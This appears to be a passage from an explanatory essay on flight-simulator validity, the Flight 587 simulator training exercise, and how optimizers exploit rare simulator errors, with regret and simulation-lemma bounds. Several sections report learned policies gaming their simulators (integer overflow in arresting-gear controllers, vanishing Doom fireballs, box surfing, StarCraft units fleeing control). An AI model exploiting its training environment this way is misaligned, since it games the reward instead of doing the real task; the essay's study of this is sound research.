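A simulator that leaves its validation envelope keeps producing smooth, plausible motion from extrapolated numbers, so a pilot may not notice. The FAA therefore requires a display that shows the instructor when the simulator has left the envelope. In the FAA's example, the airplane's path appears as a line on the map of angle of attack and sideslip, so the instructor can see which region it enters. The FAA requires at least one version of the map for flaps up and one for flaps down.

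To qualify a simulator for upset training, a pilot must fly at least three recoveries, from a nose-high attitude, a nose-low attitude and a steep bank. During these recoveries, the simulator should stay in the regions based on flight-test and wind-tunnel data. The FAA may accept a brief excursion into the extrapolated region, but instructors should know that the simulator might behave differently from the airplane there.

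The instructor also needs to see the trainee's control movements and whether the airplane has exceeded its limits. A recovery can last only a few seconds and can look successful when it is not. Rosenkrans reports an example from Jeff Schroeder, the FAA's chief scientific adviser on flight simulation. A pilot mistook a warning in turbulence for a stall and pushed the nose down, and the load then oscillated between 0.2 and 2.2 times normal gravity during the recovery. Schroeder said someone not watching the instruments closely might think the pilot had done well.

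The display protects the trainee only if an instructor acts on it. Algorithms need an automatic equivalent, such as a penalty for moving away from the data.

### Why pilots usually survive simulator errors

An error in a simulator does not necessarily harm the pilots who train in it. For several reasons, pilots are less likely than optimizers to find an error or rely on it.

Pilots spend too little time in the simulator to try millions of strange control movements. In the early 2000s, American Airlines gave its Airbus A300 pilots about 225 hours of initial training, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004). From September 2001, they returned every nine months instead of every twelve for about 25 hours of further training, including two four-hour simulator sessions.

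Pilots also follow procedures that come from outside the simulator. Trainees are taught to recover from a stall by lowering the angle of attack, so they don't have to discover this by experiment. An instructor can correct a bad technique even if the simulated airplane recovers. Pilots who have flown real airplanes may distrust a simulator that behaves oddly. And pilots generally have no reason to seek the highest possible simulated score, because using a trick that worked only in the simulator would gain them nothing in an airliner and could kill them.

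These protections are good reasons to expect a given error to do less harm to pilots than to an optimizer, but they do not make pilots immune. They work best when the procedures are sound, the instructor knows about the error, and the pilot has relevant experience to compare with the simulator. An accident in 2001 shows what can happen when these conditions are not met.

### American Airlines Flight 587

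On November 12, 2001, an Airbus A300-600 took off from John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York and flew into the wake of the airplane ahead. The first officer, who was flying, pushed the right rudder pedal. He then made five more full pedal movements, alternating left and right, until the tail fin broke off. The sequence took about 6.5 seconds. The airplane crashed into a residential area.

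The NTSB concluded that the rudder movements were unnecessary and had caused the accident. It also found that the design of the rudder controls, which were unusually sensitive at high speed, and parts of American's training program for upsets had contributed to those movements.

#### What the exercise taught

In one exercise in the program, the instructor told the pilot that the airplane was taking off behind a heavy jet. The simulator then rolled about 10 degrees to one side and past 90 degrees to the other. The NTSB considered this unrealistic for an A300. In the wake-encounter reports it examined, pilots of large airliners usually estimated that they had banked 30 degrees or less, and never more than 60.

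To make sure the airplane rolled far enough, American had also programmed the simulator to ignore the pilot's wheel and pedals until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed. Control then returned over 1.3 seconds. The pilots did not know about this, and instructors commonly told them to react quickly.

A pilot who pushed a pedal hard during the first part of the roll therefore felt no effect, though the same movement would have produced a strong response in a real A300. The NTSB thought pilots might learn to hold the controls fully over to recover as soon as they could, and might come to see wakes as violent events that call for aggressive flying.

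In December 2002, six pilots repeated the exercise for the investigators, using four set techniques that ranged from partial wheel without rudder to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees with every technique, so it gave the pilots almost no reason to prefer small control movements to large ones. Two of the six still judged full wheel and full rudder to be the worst method, because they knew from their wider knowledge of flying that they might overcontrol the airplane.

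#### The scenario or the flight model?

The NTSB criticized the exercise for its unrealistic scenario and disabled controls. American's manager of simulation engineering said that the maneuvers had stayed within the simulator's valid data and that nobody had changed the manufacturers' aerodynamic tables. If so, a display of angle of attack and sideslip would not have shown a problem.

It is less clear whether the tables themselves were accurate. The FAA could not confirm that simulators reproduced such extreme maneuvers correctly, because manufacturers had provided no flight-test data for them. In 1997, Airbus's chief test pilot had written that simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles". This is reason to doubt the tables, but not proof that they were wrong in this exercise.

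Investigators found an error in the simulated rudder pedals. At 240 knots, the A300-600's pedals should have stopped at 7.9 degrees. In the simulator, pilots pushed them to between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees, and some did not feel a stop. The software for simulating cable stretch made the rudder cables less stiff than the real ones. The error could have given pilots a false idea of how far the pedals move at high speed, although the NTSB did not use it to support its conclusion about the exercise.

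Both the scenario and the simulation had faults, but the best-supported explanation is the design of the exercise, in which American deliberately overrode the normal response to the controls. The pedal error was a modeling fault of less certain importance, and the investigators did not establish that extrapolated aerodynamic data had misled the first officer.

#### Why the protections failed

The first officer had attended only four simulator sessions in this program, one each year from 1997 to 2000. Having so little practice did not protect him from the error, because the exercise led him to it without his having to search.

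His instructors did not correct the problem either. Two of the three the NTSB interviewed said they taught pilots to use some rudder in the exercise, and all three stressed reacting quickly. He also could not easily have relied on experience, because airline pilots rarely make large rudder movements at high speed. Pilots' experience, like flight-test data, comes mostly from ordinary conditions, so pilots may be least able to recognize simulator errors in the conditions where those errors are most likely.

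American had received warnings. In May 1997, its managing director of flight operations technical wrote that the simulators did not accurately reproduce the airplane's behavior at high angles of attack and were "very likely" to give pilots false confidence. That August, Airbus, Boeing and the FAA jointly praised the program but criticized its emphasis on the rudder. American's chief pilot replied that the airline did not advocate using "rudder first" or "rudder only". The airline also added a segment on proper rudder use to a training video.

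The accident is strong evidence that simulator training can teach dangerous habits, but weaker evidence that it did so in this case. The NTSB wrote that the exercise "could have" given the first officer a false view of wakes and unsuitable control strategies. He also tended to overreact to wakes, and the ground school had encouraged the use of rudder. The term "model exploitation", as applied to optimizers, also fits poorly here because he was not searching for a higher simulated score.

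After the accident, American changed the exercise so that the instructor freezes the simulator in the unusual attitude and discusses it with the pilot before the recovery begins. The instructor also no longer attributes the roll to a heavy jet's wake. The FAA now requires that instructors have guidance on any simulator function that must be disabled for an upset scenario. This requirement would have covered the disabled controls, which the map of angle of attack and sideslip could not show.

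### Does the stall model have to be exact?

Rosenkrans reports Schroeder's description of a 2013 FAA experiment on how much the accuracy of a stall model matters to pilots. Ten test pilots judged the realism of four stall models, including the unmodified one that came with the simulator. Nine of the pilots had stalled a real Boeing 737, and one had done so more than 500 times.

In another part of the experiment, 40 Boeing 747 airline pilots trained on the various models until they were proficient at recovering from several stalls. The researchers then checked them all on a model that Boeing had developed for that specific type of airplane. This is a much better test of training than checking pilots on the models they practiced with, because a technique that depended on one model's errors might fail on Boeing's.

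Schroeder and four co-authors published the study through the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics in 2014. According to the FAA's summary, they found that stall models derived by analysis could be effective for training if an expert pilot had thoroughly evaluated them. The summary omits the 40 pilots' scores, so readers cannot tell from it how large any differences between the groups were. One co-author worked for Bihrle Applied Research, which develops such models.

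The study's test pilots also stressed the importance of the strong shaking that develops as a stall deepens, which may be the only distinctive warning on some airplanes. The researchers had made the simulator shake 2.5 times as strongly as before. Some airlines wanted permission to reduce the shaking to protect their equipment, but the FAA's simulator went through about 700 stalls in five weeks without reported damage. The FAA allowed reductions only where a simulator's limits required them.

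The experiment supports the FAA's view that pilots can learn a sound recovery from an inexact model. It is limited evidence about real flight, because the final check also took place in a simulator. It is also limited evidence about optimizers, because the pilots were learning a known procedure for a few selected stalls and were not free to search the whole model for the recovery that scored best.

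## How an optimizer reaches rare simulator errors

An optimizer is more likely than a pilot to end up relying on a rare simulator error. It runs far more simulated flight. It keeps the policies with the highest scores, and errors have often inflated those scores. It also adjusts the policy to repeat whatever raised the score, so it encounters score-raising errors increasingly often.

### Volume

Suppose that a pilot spends 40 hours in a simulator that calculates 50 steps a second. The 40 hours are only an illustration. The pilot experiences

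40 × 3,600 × 50 = 7.2 million steps

Suppose a learning program runs 4,096 copies of the simulator in parallel and advances each copy by 100 steps before it updates the policy. That number of copies is realistic, since Aljalbout and colleagues describe simulators that run thousands of robots at once. Each update uses 409,600 steps, so the program passes the pilot's total during its 18th update. By then, each copy has simulated only 36 seconds of flight.

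If a simulator error occurs on average once in 10 million steps, the pilot will encounter it 0.7 times on average, with about an even chance of never seeing it. The program will encounter it an average of 41 times in 1,000 updates. This difference comes only from the program running more steps and doesn't include any effect of learning.

Optimizers are more dangerous partly because of volume and partly because all 4,096 copies run one policy. If exploiting an error increases the reward in one copy, the next update changes the behavior in all of them. A thousand pilots with 40 hours each would meet the same error about 720 times, but hardly any of them would teach it to the others.

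The calculation also assumes that the pilot and the program encounter the error at the same rate, which is unlikely. A new policy moves the controls almost at random and can quickly reach conditions that a pilot would avoid. But a policy that crashes soon after take-off will not encounter any errors in the landing model until it has learned to fly.

### Selection

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 policies, each of which would score 100 in the real airplane. The simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The engineer picks the policy with the highest simulated score, which will be about 116, because the largest of 1,000 such errors is on average 3.2 standard deviations above zero. In the airplane, the policy scores 100. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006.

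| Number of equally good policies | Average inflation of the top score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of policies. Policies from the same training run also tend to be similar and share errors, so 1,000 of them may inflate the score only as much as a far smaller number of independent ones would. The engineer in this example expected too high a score but did no worse by choosing this policy, since every other policy would also have scored 100.

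Selection can work well even in an inexact simulator. If the policies' real scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the errors still have a standard deviation of 5, the top simulated score will be about 36 points above the average. About 29 of those points are real and 7 are error.

But a normal distribution describes many small inaccuracies better than one rare, large one. Suppose instead that each policy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of benefiting from a fault worth 50 points, and that the simulator is otherwise perfect. The average error is then 0.05 points and the standard deviation is 1.6. Among 1,000 equally good policies, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one benefits from the fault and scores highest because of it. The fault therefore inflates the top score by about 32 points on average, or 20 standard deviations. An engineer who checked 50 of the policies at random against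 the real airplane would have a 95 percent chance of finding no error.

Engineers add another round of selection when they try many training settings and keep the best run. In Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, a researcher recalls that he and his colleagues used tuned settings to train a simulated running cheetah, which found what he calls "quite a flashy solution". Another researcher commented on AI programs breaking their simulations.

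### Simulation optimization bias

Engineers often do not know a robot's exact masses or friction. One response is to create several simulators with different values and train a policy to do well on average across them. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the resulting overestimate as the *simulation optimization bias*:

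b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

Here θ is a policy, Ĵₙ(θ) is its average score on the n simulators the engineer drew, and J(θ) is its average score over all the simulators the engineer could have drawn. Each maximum is over all policies, and E is the average over possible draws.

The bias cannot be negative. The policy that is best overall is always one of the candidates, so on any draw of simulators, the top score is at least as high as that policy's score. Averaged over many draws, that policy's score is max J(θ), so the average top score cannot be lower. This holds even if the simulators' masses and friction values are right on average.

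For example, suppose an airplane's drag is equally likely to be low or high. Policy A scores 10 with low drag and 0 with high drag, and policy B does the reverse, so each has a true average of 5. An engineer who draws one simulator will always find a policy that scores 10 on it, so the bias is 5. With two simulators, the top score is 10 if they have the same drag and 5 if they differ, which gives an average of 7.5 and a bias of 2.5. With four simulators, the bias is about 1.9. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias never increases as the engineer draws more simulators.

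In another example, a person sits in a catapult on either Mars or Venus and has to set the spring so that the shot goes as low as possible, without knowing which planet they are on. With 30 samples of the two planets, the bias is about 0.9 meters of height.

#### How to estimate it

Nobody can compute J(θ) exactly if there are infinitely many possible simulators. Muratore and colleagues instead train a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then draw a new set and train a reference policy on it, starting from the candidate. They run both policies on the new set with the same starting positions and random noise. The reference should score higher because it has trained on those simulators.

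The difference in score estimates how far the candidate falls short of the best possible policy. On average the estimate is too high by the simulation optimization bias, so a small difference is evidence of a small bias. Muratore and colleagues repeat the comparison with several references and calculate an upper confidence limit. If the limit is above a chosen threshold, they start again with more simulators. Training does not always find the best policy, so a reference sometimes scores lower than the candidate. In that case they substitute a better reference if they have one, and otherwise count the difference as zero.

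This method can detect that a policy fits a few simulators too closely, but not that all the simulators are wrong in the same way, because all the comparisons take place in simulators of the same family. For example, if every simulator gives a stalled wing too much lift, the candidate and the references can all exploit that error, and the difference between them may be close to zero.

Muratore and colleagues also tested policies on two real machines, a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in only one simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed all but two ball trials and every pole trial, while policies trained in randomized simulators mostly worked.

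These failures show that the loss can be large, but not that the policies had exploited errors. A policy can also fail because of an error it did not have to search for, one that affected everything it did in training. For example, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues note in their review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that simulators often underestimate friction, which can lead to motor commands too weak to get a robot moving.

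### Direction

Unlike volume and selection, training changes how a policy behaves. Suppose a new policy exploits a simulator error in 1 of every 100,000 simulated flights, which raises its score, and each update multiplies the odds of this behavior by 1.1.

| Updates | Share of flights that take advantage of the error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 73 | 1% |
| 121 | 50% |
| 169 | 99% |

If the error lowered the score instead, and each update divided the odds by 1.1, the behavior would appear in only about 1 in 10 billion flights after 121 updates. Training therefore amplifies only the errors that raise the score. Even if a simulator has just as many errors that lower the score, the trained policy will mostly encounter the ones that raise it.

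The steady growth in the table is a simplification. At a rate of once in 10 million steps, the 4,096 copies would encounter the error only about once in 24 updates, so most early updates would contain no information about it. With many algorithms, growth also starts more slowly than in the table, because the average update toward a behavior is proportional to how often the behavior occurs. Growth speeds up once the behavior is common enough to appear in every batch.

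*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a ranking reversal exists if some small change to a policy would raise its simulated score and lower its real one. But training may not make that change, because it usually moves the policy in the direction that raises the simulated score fastest, which combines many changes.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, its landing technique and the time it spends in a faulty region of the simulator. Each unit of technique adds 4 points to both the simulated and the real score. Each unit of time in the faulty region adds 3 points in simulation but subtracts 5 in reality. The simulated score rises fastest if technique increases by 4 units for every 3 units of time in the faulty region. This step adds 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 25 points in simulation and 4 × 4 − 5 × 3 = 1 point in reality. The policy has begun to exploit the simulator but still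 improves slightly in reality.

Later, the technique can't improve further, and only the time in the faulty region can still increase. Another 3 units add 9 points to the simulated score and subtract 15 from the real one. The simulated score rises throughout, so an engineer who watches only that score will not notice when the real one starts to fall.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes a similar case in the computer game StarCraft II. Researchers were training programs to command small groups of soldiers in battle, and the rising rewards suggested that the training was going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the soldiers had run out of the area where the trained programs controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently.

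The collection appeared in August 2026, but its chapter on exploited environments draws on papers published between 2002 and 2024. The chapter is good evidence that such exploits happen, though not of how often they happen, particularly in current training, because researchers seldom write up runs in which nothing surprising happened.

### How a search can miss an error

An optimizer may never find a serious error if the policy cannot reach it. In a common benchmark, a simulated humanoid learns to walk, and the simulator restarts the trial if its torso drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues report that when Batra and colleagues removed this rule in a search for unusual gaits, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to glide forward on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. This shows that a restart rule can keep an optimizer from exploring a whole region of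 a simulator and finding any errors there, although the gliding itself was not necessarily an error in the physics.

An optimizer can also become able to exploit an error late in training. Baker and colleagues trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The simulator let players push themselves along even when they were not on the ground. The seekers eventually learned to climb a ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to where the others were hiding. The fault was there from the start, but the seekers could use it only after they had learned to handle boxes and ramps. A policy's behavior in the first thousand updates of a training run may therefore be a poor guide to the errors it will exploit in the next thousand.

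An error can also be reachable in principle but too hard to find by chance. Suppose it raises the score only after ten particular control movements in a row, with five options for each movement. A policy that moves at random has a 1-in-9.8-million chance of producing the sequence. If every step is a fresh attempt, the 4,096 copies will produce it about once in 24 updates. A sequence of 20 movements would take over 200 million updates. If the first few movements already raise the score a little, however, training can learn the sequence piece by piece. Whether partial sequences raise the score therefore matters much more than the number of movements.

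Finally, training will not lead a policy to exploit an error unless doing so raises the total score. An error might not affect the score, or it might add 2 points but require abrupt control movements that subtract 3. Whether exploiting an error raises the score depends on the reward as well as the simulator. The policy that floated toward the runway in an earlier example scored well partly because the engineer's reward counted fuel. If the engineer had rewarded only punctuality, the same error might not have helped. An error that was harmless for one task can also become worth exploiting when an engineer uses the simulator for another.

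### Feldt's aircraft-arresting controllers

Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, evolved 80 programs to control a system that stops aircraft on a runway. In genetic programming, the computer scores a population of programs in a simulator, combines parts of the better ones, makes random changes and repeats. In the runway system, the aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program sets the brake pressure on the drums. The program has to stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms smoothly, without overstraining the brakes, the aircraft or the pilot.

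The project is best known for a story about numerical overflow. Some of the evolved programs braked so violently that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the simulator recorded it as zero. The simulator therefore gave excellent scores for gentle braking to programs that would have wrecked the aircraft. A 16-bit counter, for example, can hold numbers up to 65,535 and returns to zero at 65,536, as a car's odometer does after its highest reading.

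Dharna and colleagues note that stories from this field mostly circulated informally until Lehman and colleagues published a collection in 2020, so the details of the overflow are less reliable than the published design of the experiment. But the story is a plausible example of an error that some kinds of search would miss. To reach the overflow in small steps, a program would have to brake harder and harder, and its score would get worse until the number returned to zero. A random change can skip those steps, for example by turning an addition into a multiplication.

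Feldt wanted to make software more reliable by having several programs do the same task and taking a majority vote, which can overrule a faulty program if the programs fail in different situations. To make the programs different, he ran the evolution five times with each of 16 settings. He found that they did fail differently, although this was less true of the best ones. But the same simulator had scored them all, and Feldt warned that it was crucial for this environment to be free from errors because it was "a single point of failure". If most of the programs exploit the same simulator error, the majority vote will be wrong too.

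### Fireballs that never form

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used an evolutionary method to train a small policy inside a learned simulator of a scene from the video game *Doom*, then tested it in the real game. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room, and the score is the number of steps survived, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counts as solving the task. To build the simulator, the researchers recorded 10,000 games played with random moves and trained neural networks on them to predict a compressed form of the next image and whether the player would die.

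In early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that had effects impossible in the real game. In some games, its movements kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the player could make it disappear by moving in a certain way.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the policy could do this. The simulator's predictions were wrong in situations unlike those in the recorded games, and the policy usually found such tricks there. The policy also had access to the simulator's internal memory, which a player of the real game never sees, so it could learn which movements would disturb the predictions.

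The researchers made such tricks harder by raising the simulator's *temperature*, which controls how random its predictions are. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each policy in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
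| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

The disappearing fireballs are a better example of a search finding a rare error than the more dramatic result at temperature 0.10. At 0.10, the simulated monsters never shoot, whatever the player does, so almost any policy would get a near-perfect score. In the fireball case, the policy had to move in a particular way to make the fireballs disappear. Ha and Schmidhuber do not report how that policy scored in the real game.

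The table also contains evidence against the argument that inexact simulators are unsafe for training. The learned simulator could not keep track of the number of monsters, yet training in it at a temperature of 1.15 produced a policy that beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. At that setting the simulator was harder than the game, so its errors mostly put the policy at a disadvantage. But an engineer who chose the temperature by simulated score would have picked 0.10, which gave the worst result in the real game.

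## What passing a set of tests implies for an optimized policy

Suppose a program has to choose once between two actions. Action A earns 0.8 points both in the simulator and in reality. Action B earns 1.0 in the simulator and 0 in reality. An engineer checks the simulator against 10,000 real trials, only one of which used action B. The simulator is exactly right about A and wrong by 1.0 about B, so its average error in the tests is

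(9,999 × 0 + 1 × 1.0) / 10,000 = 0.0001

Although that looks excellent, the optimizer compares 0.8 with 1.0 and picks B, and in reality the program earns nothing. A single comparison is enough to cause this error, without millions of trials.

The loss (simulated score minus real score) is 1.0. The engineer has also given up the 0.8 points that A would have earned. Researchers call this the *regret*, the real score of the best available policy minus that of the chosen one. The loss can be large even when the regret is zero, as in the optimizer's curse, where an engineer picks among equally good policies and expects too high a score from the one they pick.

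### From the tests' average to the policy's

The figure of 0.0001 is an average over the tests' visit distribution, in which B has a share of 1 in 10,000. In the optimized policy's visit distribution, B has a share of 1. Let ν(s, a) be the share of the tests at state s and action a, D(s, a) the policy's share, and e(s, a) the simulator's error there. The average error under the policy is then

Σ D × e = Σ ν × (D / ν) × e ≤ c × Σ ν × e

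where c is the largest value of D / ν. The policy's average error is therefore at most the tests' average error times the largest ratio of the two visit distributions. In the example, c is 10,000, and 10,000 × 0.0001 is exactly the error of 1.0 that the policy meets.

The bound is usually looser than that. In the earlier example of an approach simulator with 1,000 cells, a survey that visited every cell equally found an average error of about 12 feet per minute. A policy that spends half its time in the faulty cell visits it 500 times as often as the survey did, so the bound is 500 times the survey's average, or about 6,000 feet per minute. The policy's actual average error is 1,005 feet per minute. The bound is higher because it must hold even if all the error lies in the cell that the policy visits most often relative to the survey.

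If the policy uses a cell that the tests don't cover, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. The ratio is small, and a pass is informative, when the policy's flying is similar to the flying in the tests, as is roughly true of airline pilots in training.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this bound for policies that act over many steps. Their engineer fits a model to random samples from ν and then searches for the best policy in that model. If the search succeeds, the regret compared with any other policy is at most

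½ × (c₁ + c₂) × H × ε

Here c₁ is the largest visit ratio for the chosen policy, and c₂ is the largest for the policy it is compared with. ε is the average error in predicting the next state, and H is a factor that grows roughly with the square of the number of steps that matter. Both ratios appear because the model can overestimate the chosen policy's performance and underestimate the other's. Ross and Bagnell construct cases in which the regret equals the bound, so no general bound based on the same quantities can be tighter.

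They consider c₂ unavoidable, since nobody can expect to match a policy that spends its time where there are hardly any data. They call c₁ the method's major drawback, because the engineer cannot know the chosen policy in advance. They also think the worst case is likely in practice, because the model may make a region with little data look much better than it is, and the search then favors policies that go there. If all the data come from running an existing policy, the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the old one.

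Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make the same point about a model that is 99 percent accurate on average but wrong about one crucial step, which a policy can learn to repeat. They also make the stronger claim that powerful optimizers "inevitably" exploit minor inaccuracies. The bound does not support this claim, because it only limits how badly a policy can do, and a policy that never reaches an error, or gains nothing from it, will do much better than that limit.

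### The simulation lemma

An engineer who cannot predict which states the policy will reach can use the worst-case error instead of an average. The standard result of this kind is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It measures error, δ, as the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong outcomes. If the real airplane stalls 3 percent of the time in a certain gust and the simulated one stalls 2 percent of the time, δ is 0.01. The lemma requires a limit on δ that holds for every state and action.

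It also needs a discount factor γ, which makes a reward t steps ahead count for γᵗ of its value. The weights for all steps add up to h = 1 / (1 − γ), called the *effective horizon*. If γ is 0.99, h is 100 steps, and a policy that can earn at most 1 point per step can score at most 100.

If the simulator has the rewards right, the original lemma limits the difference between a policy's simulated and real scores to

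γ × δ × h²

The horizon is squared because an error can happen at any step and can spoil all the steps after it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace this with

h − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

The table compares the two for an effective horizon of 100 steps.

| Worst-case error δ | Original bound, points | Lobel and Parr's bound, points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
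| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 66.4 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

Since no score can exceed 100, the original bound is useless in the last two rows. Its proof adds another share δ of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has reached 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the real and simulated futures still have in common. After t steps this is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, which never falls below zero and is about half after 69 steps when δ is 0.01.

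They also prove that their bound cannot be improved, using a pair of models that reaches it. In a flying version of this pair, the simulated airplane stays in the air forever and earns 1 point per step. The real one behaves identically, except that at each step it has a 1 percent chance of entering an unrecoverable stall, after which it earns nothing. The policy scores 100 in simulation and about 50 in reality, so an error of 1 percent per step can halve the score.

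The regret can be up to twice the difference in score, because the simulator may overrate the policy that the optimizer picks and underrate the best one.

#### A fixed policy is easier to bound

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider a company that wants to use an inexact simulator to improve on its current strategy. The company knows an upper limit on the simulator's error at each state and action. If it adopts the policy that scores highest in the simulator, the regret bound depends on the largest of these limits. Petrik and colleagues warn that the new policy is not guaranteed to do as well as the current strategy.

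A tighter bound holds for a policy that the company has already fixed. Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh prove in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2018) that the difference between such a policy's simulated and real scores is bounded by the error limits at the states it visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and the simulator is perfect except in one region, where δ may be as high as 0.1. If a policy spends 0.1 percent of its discounted time in that region, its two scores differ by at most about 2 points. The bound on regret that uses only the largest error is 3,960 points, although no two scores can differ by more than 200.

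The same simulator can therefore be shown to be good enough for one policy, even though the general bound for any policy the optimizer might choose is useless. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses a version of the lemma that weights errors by how often the policy visits each state in the simulator, which an engineer can count without flying the airplane. The engineer still has to know how large the errors at those states could be.

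### Could a simulator at least get the ranking right?

An optimizer needs only a correct ranking of policies, so a simulator that overstated every score by 20 points would still lead it to the best one. Other inexact simulators might also rank all policies correctly.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that when the set of policies is large, a simulator that ranks them differently from reality almost always puts at least one pair in the wrong order. The theorem applies to any set containing a policy whose action probabilities an engineer can adjust slightly in every direction without leaving the set. It also assumes that neither the simulator nor reality gives every policy the same score. Under these conditions, a simulator cannot avoid reversing a pair by giving some policies equal scores when it cannot distinguish them.

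The proof builds on the earlier point that if a small adjustment to a policy raises its simulated score and lowers its real one, the two scores rank the original and adjusted policies in opposite orders. Such an adjustment exists whenever the simulated and real scores rise fastest in different directions. If those directions agree throughout even a small region of policies, the mathematical form of the scores implies that the two rankings agree everywhere.

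The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and the paper leaves continuous quantities such as airspeed to future work. The theorem is also about rankings, so a simulator can predict badly and still be harmless. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts camera images very badly, but it scores every policy correctly if the static has no effect on the task.

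The theorem also does not cover a short list of policies. In one of the paper's examples, every possible simulator correctly ranks three policies: one that earns the full reward at every step, one that earns nothing, and one that falls in between.

A reversal can also be tiny. Suppose a policy can vary only the height x, in feet, at which it starts to raise the nose for landing. Its real score is 100 − (x − 30)² and its simulated score is 100 − (x − 31)². The simulator ranks every pair of heights between 30 and 31 feet in the wrong order. The optimizer picks 31 feet and scores 99 in reality instead of 100. This simulator would be exploitable under the theorem, but hardly any engineer would mind the one-point loss.

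Restricting the search to good policies does not remove reversals, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any given margin of the best. But if the margin is 0.1 points of real score, a reversal inside that set can lower the real score by at most 0.1 points. The theorem therefore gives a strong reason not to look for a simulator with no reversals, but it is only weak evidence that a given reversal is dangerous.

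### A safe horizon of 11 steps

Because small reversals may not matter, the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. It calls a reversal larger than ε if the simulator prefers one policy by more than ε points and reality prefers the other by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a worst-case error of δ, there is no such reversal as long as the effective horizon is at most

½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

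For an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1 point, this is

½ × [2 + √(0 + 400)] = 11 steps

A policy can score at most 11 points over such a horizon, so the 1-point tolerance is about 9 percent of the maximum. The regret could be larger than the tolerance because the formula excludes only cases where both preferences exceed 1 point. Lobel and Parr's argument limits the regret to 2 points at this horizon.

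Making the simulator 100 times as accurate extends the horizon only to 101 steps. At 50 steps a second, 11 steps last 0.22 seconds, and a three-minute approach takes 9,000 steps. Excluding reversals larger than 1 point over the whole approach would require an error below about 1 in 81 million. A tolerance of 1 point out of 9,000 is unreasonably strict, but even a tolerance of 10 percent of the maximum score requires an error below about 1 in 81,000.

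These numbers show how little a worst-case error figure can guarantee over a long task, but they do not mean that training for longer than 11 steps will fail. The paper proves that the formula is exact by constructing two simulators, one where an action is safe and one where the same action is dangerous. An engineer whose simulator is wrong in less harmful ways can plan much further ahead, but cannot prove this from δ alone.

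### Errors in knots and degrees

Flight-simulator tolerances are in knots, degrees and feet, which can't usefully be put into the safe-horizon formula. Suppose a simulator and an airplane are both deterministic, meaning that the same state and controls always lead to the same next state. From a given state, the airplane reaches 150 knots and the simulator 150.001. The simulator puts all its probability on 150.001 and none on 150, so δ is 1, its largest possible value. It would also be 1 if the simulator had predicted 250 knots. For a tolerance of 1 point, the safe horizon is 2 steps in both cases.

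Random gusts can make δ better reflect the size of an error. If gusts give the next speed a standard deviation of 1 knot and the simulator's average is off by 0.01 knots, the real and simulated distributions overlap almost completely, and δ is about 0.004. Rounding speeds to whole knots is less reliable, because two almost identical speeds on either side of a rounding boundary still count as completely different.

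*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) recommends the *Wasserstein distance*, which accounts for how far predictions are from reality. It is the smallest average distance one would have to move the simulator's probability to match reality. For the two deterministic predictions above, it is 0.001 knots and 100 knots.

#### How small errors grow

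The distance between the simulated and the real state can grow as the simulation runs. Suppose that each step is wrong by at most Δ, and that two nearby states move apart by a factor of at most K per step when they receive the same controls. After each step, the old difference has grown by at most K and the new step has added at most Δ. After n steps, the difference is therefore at most

Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

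Asadi and colleagues prove this for random dynamics as well and show that the difference can equal the bound when the dynamics are deterministic and linear. The table uses a step error of 0.01.

| Growth per step | Largest difference after 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks 5% | 0.08 | 0.2 |
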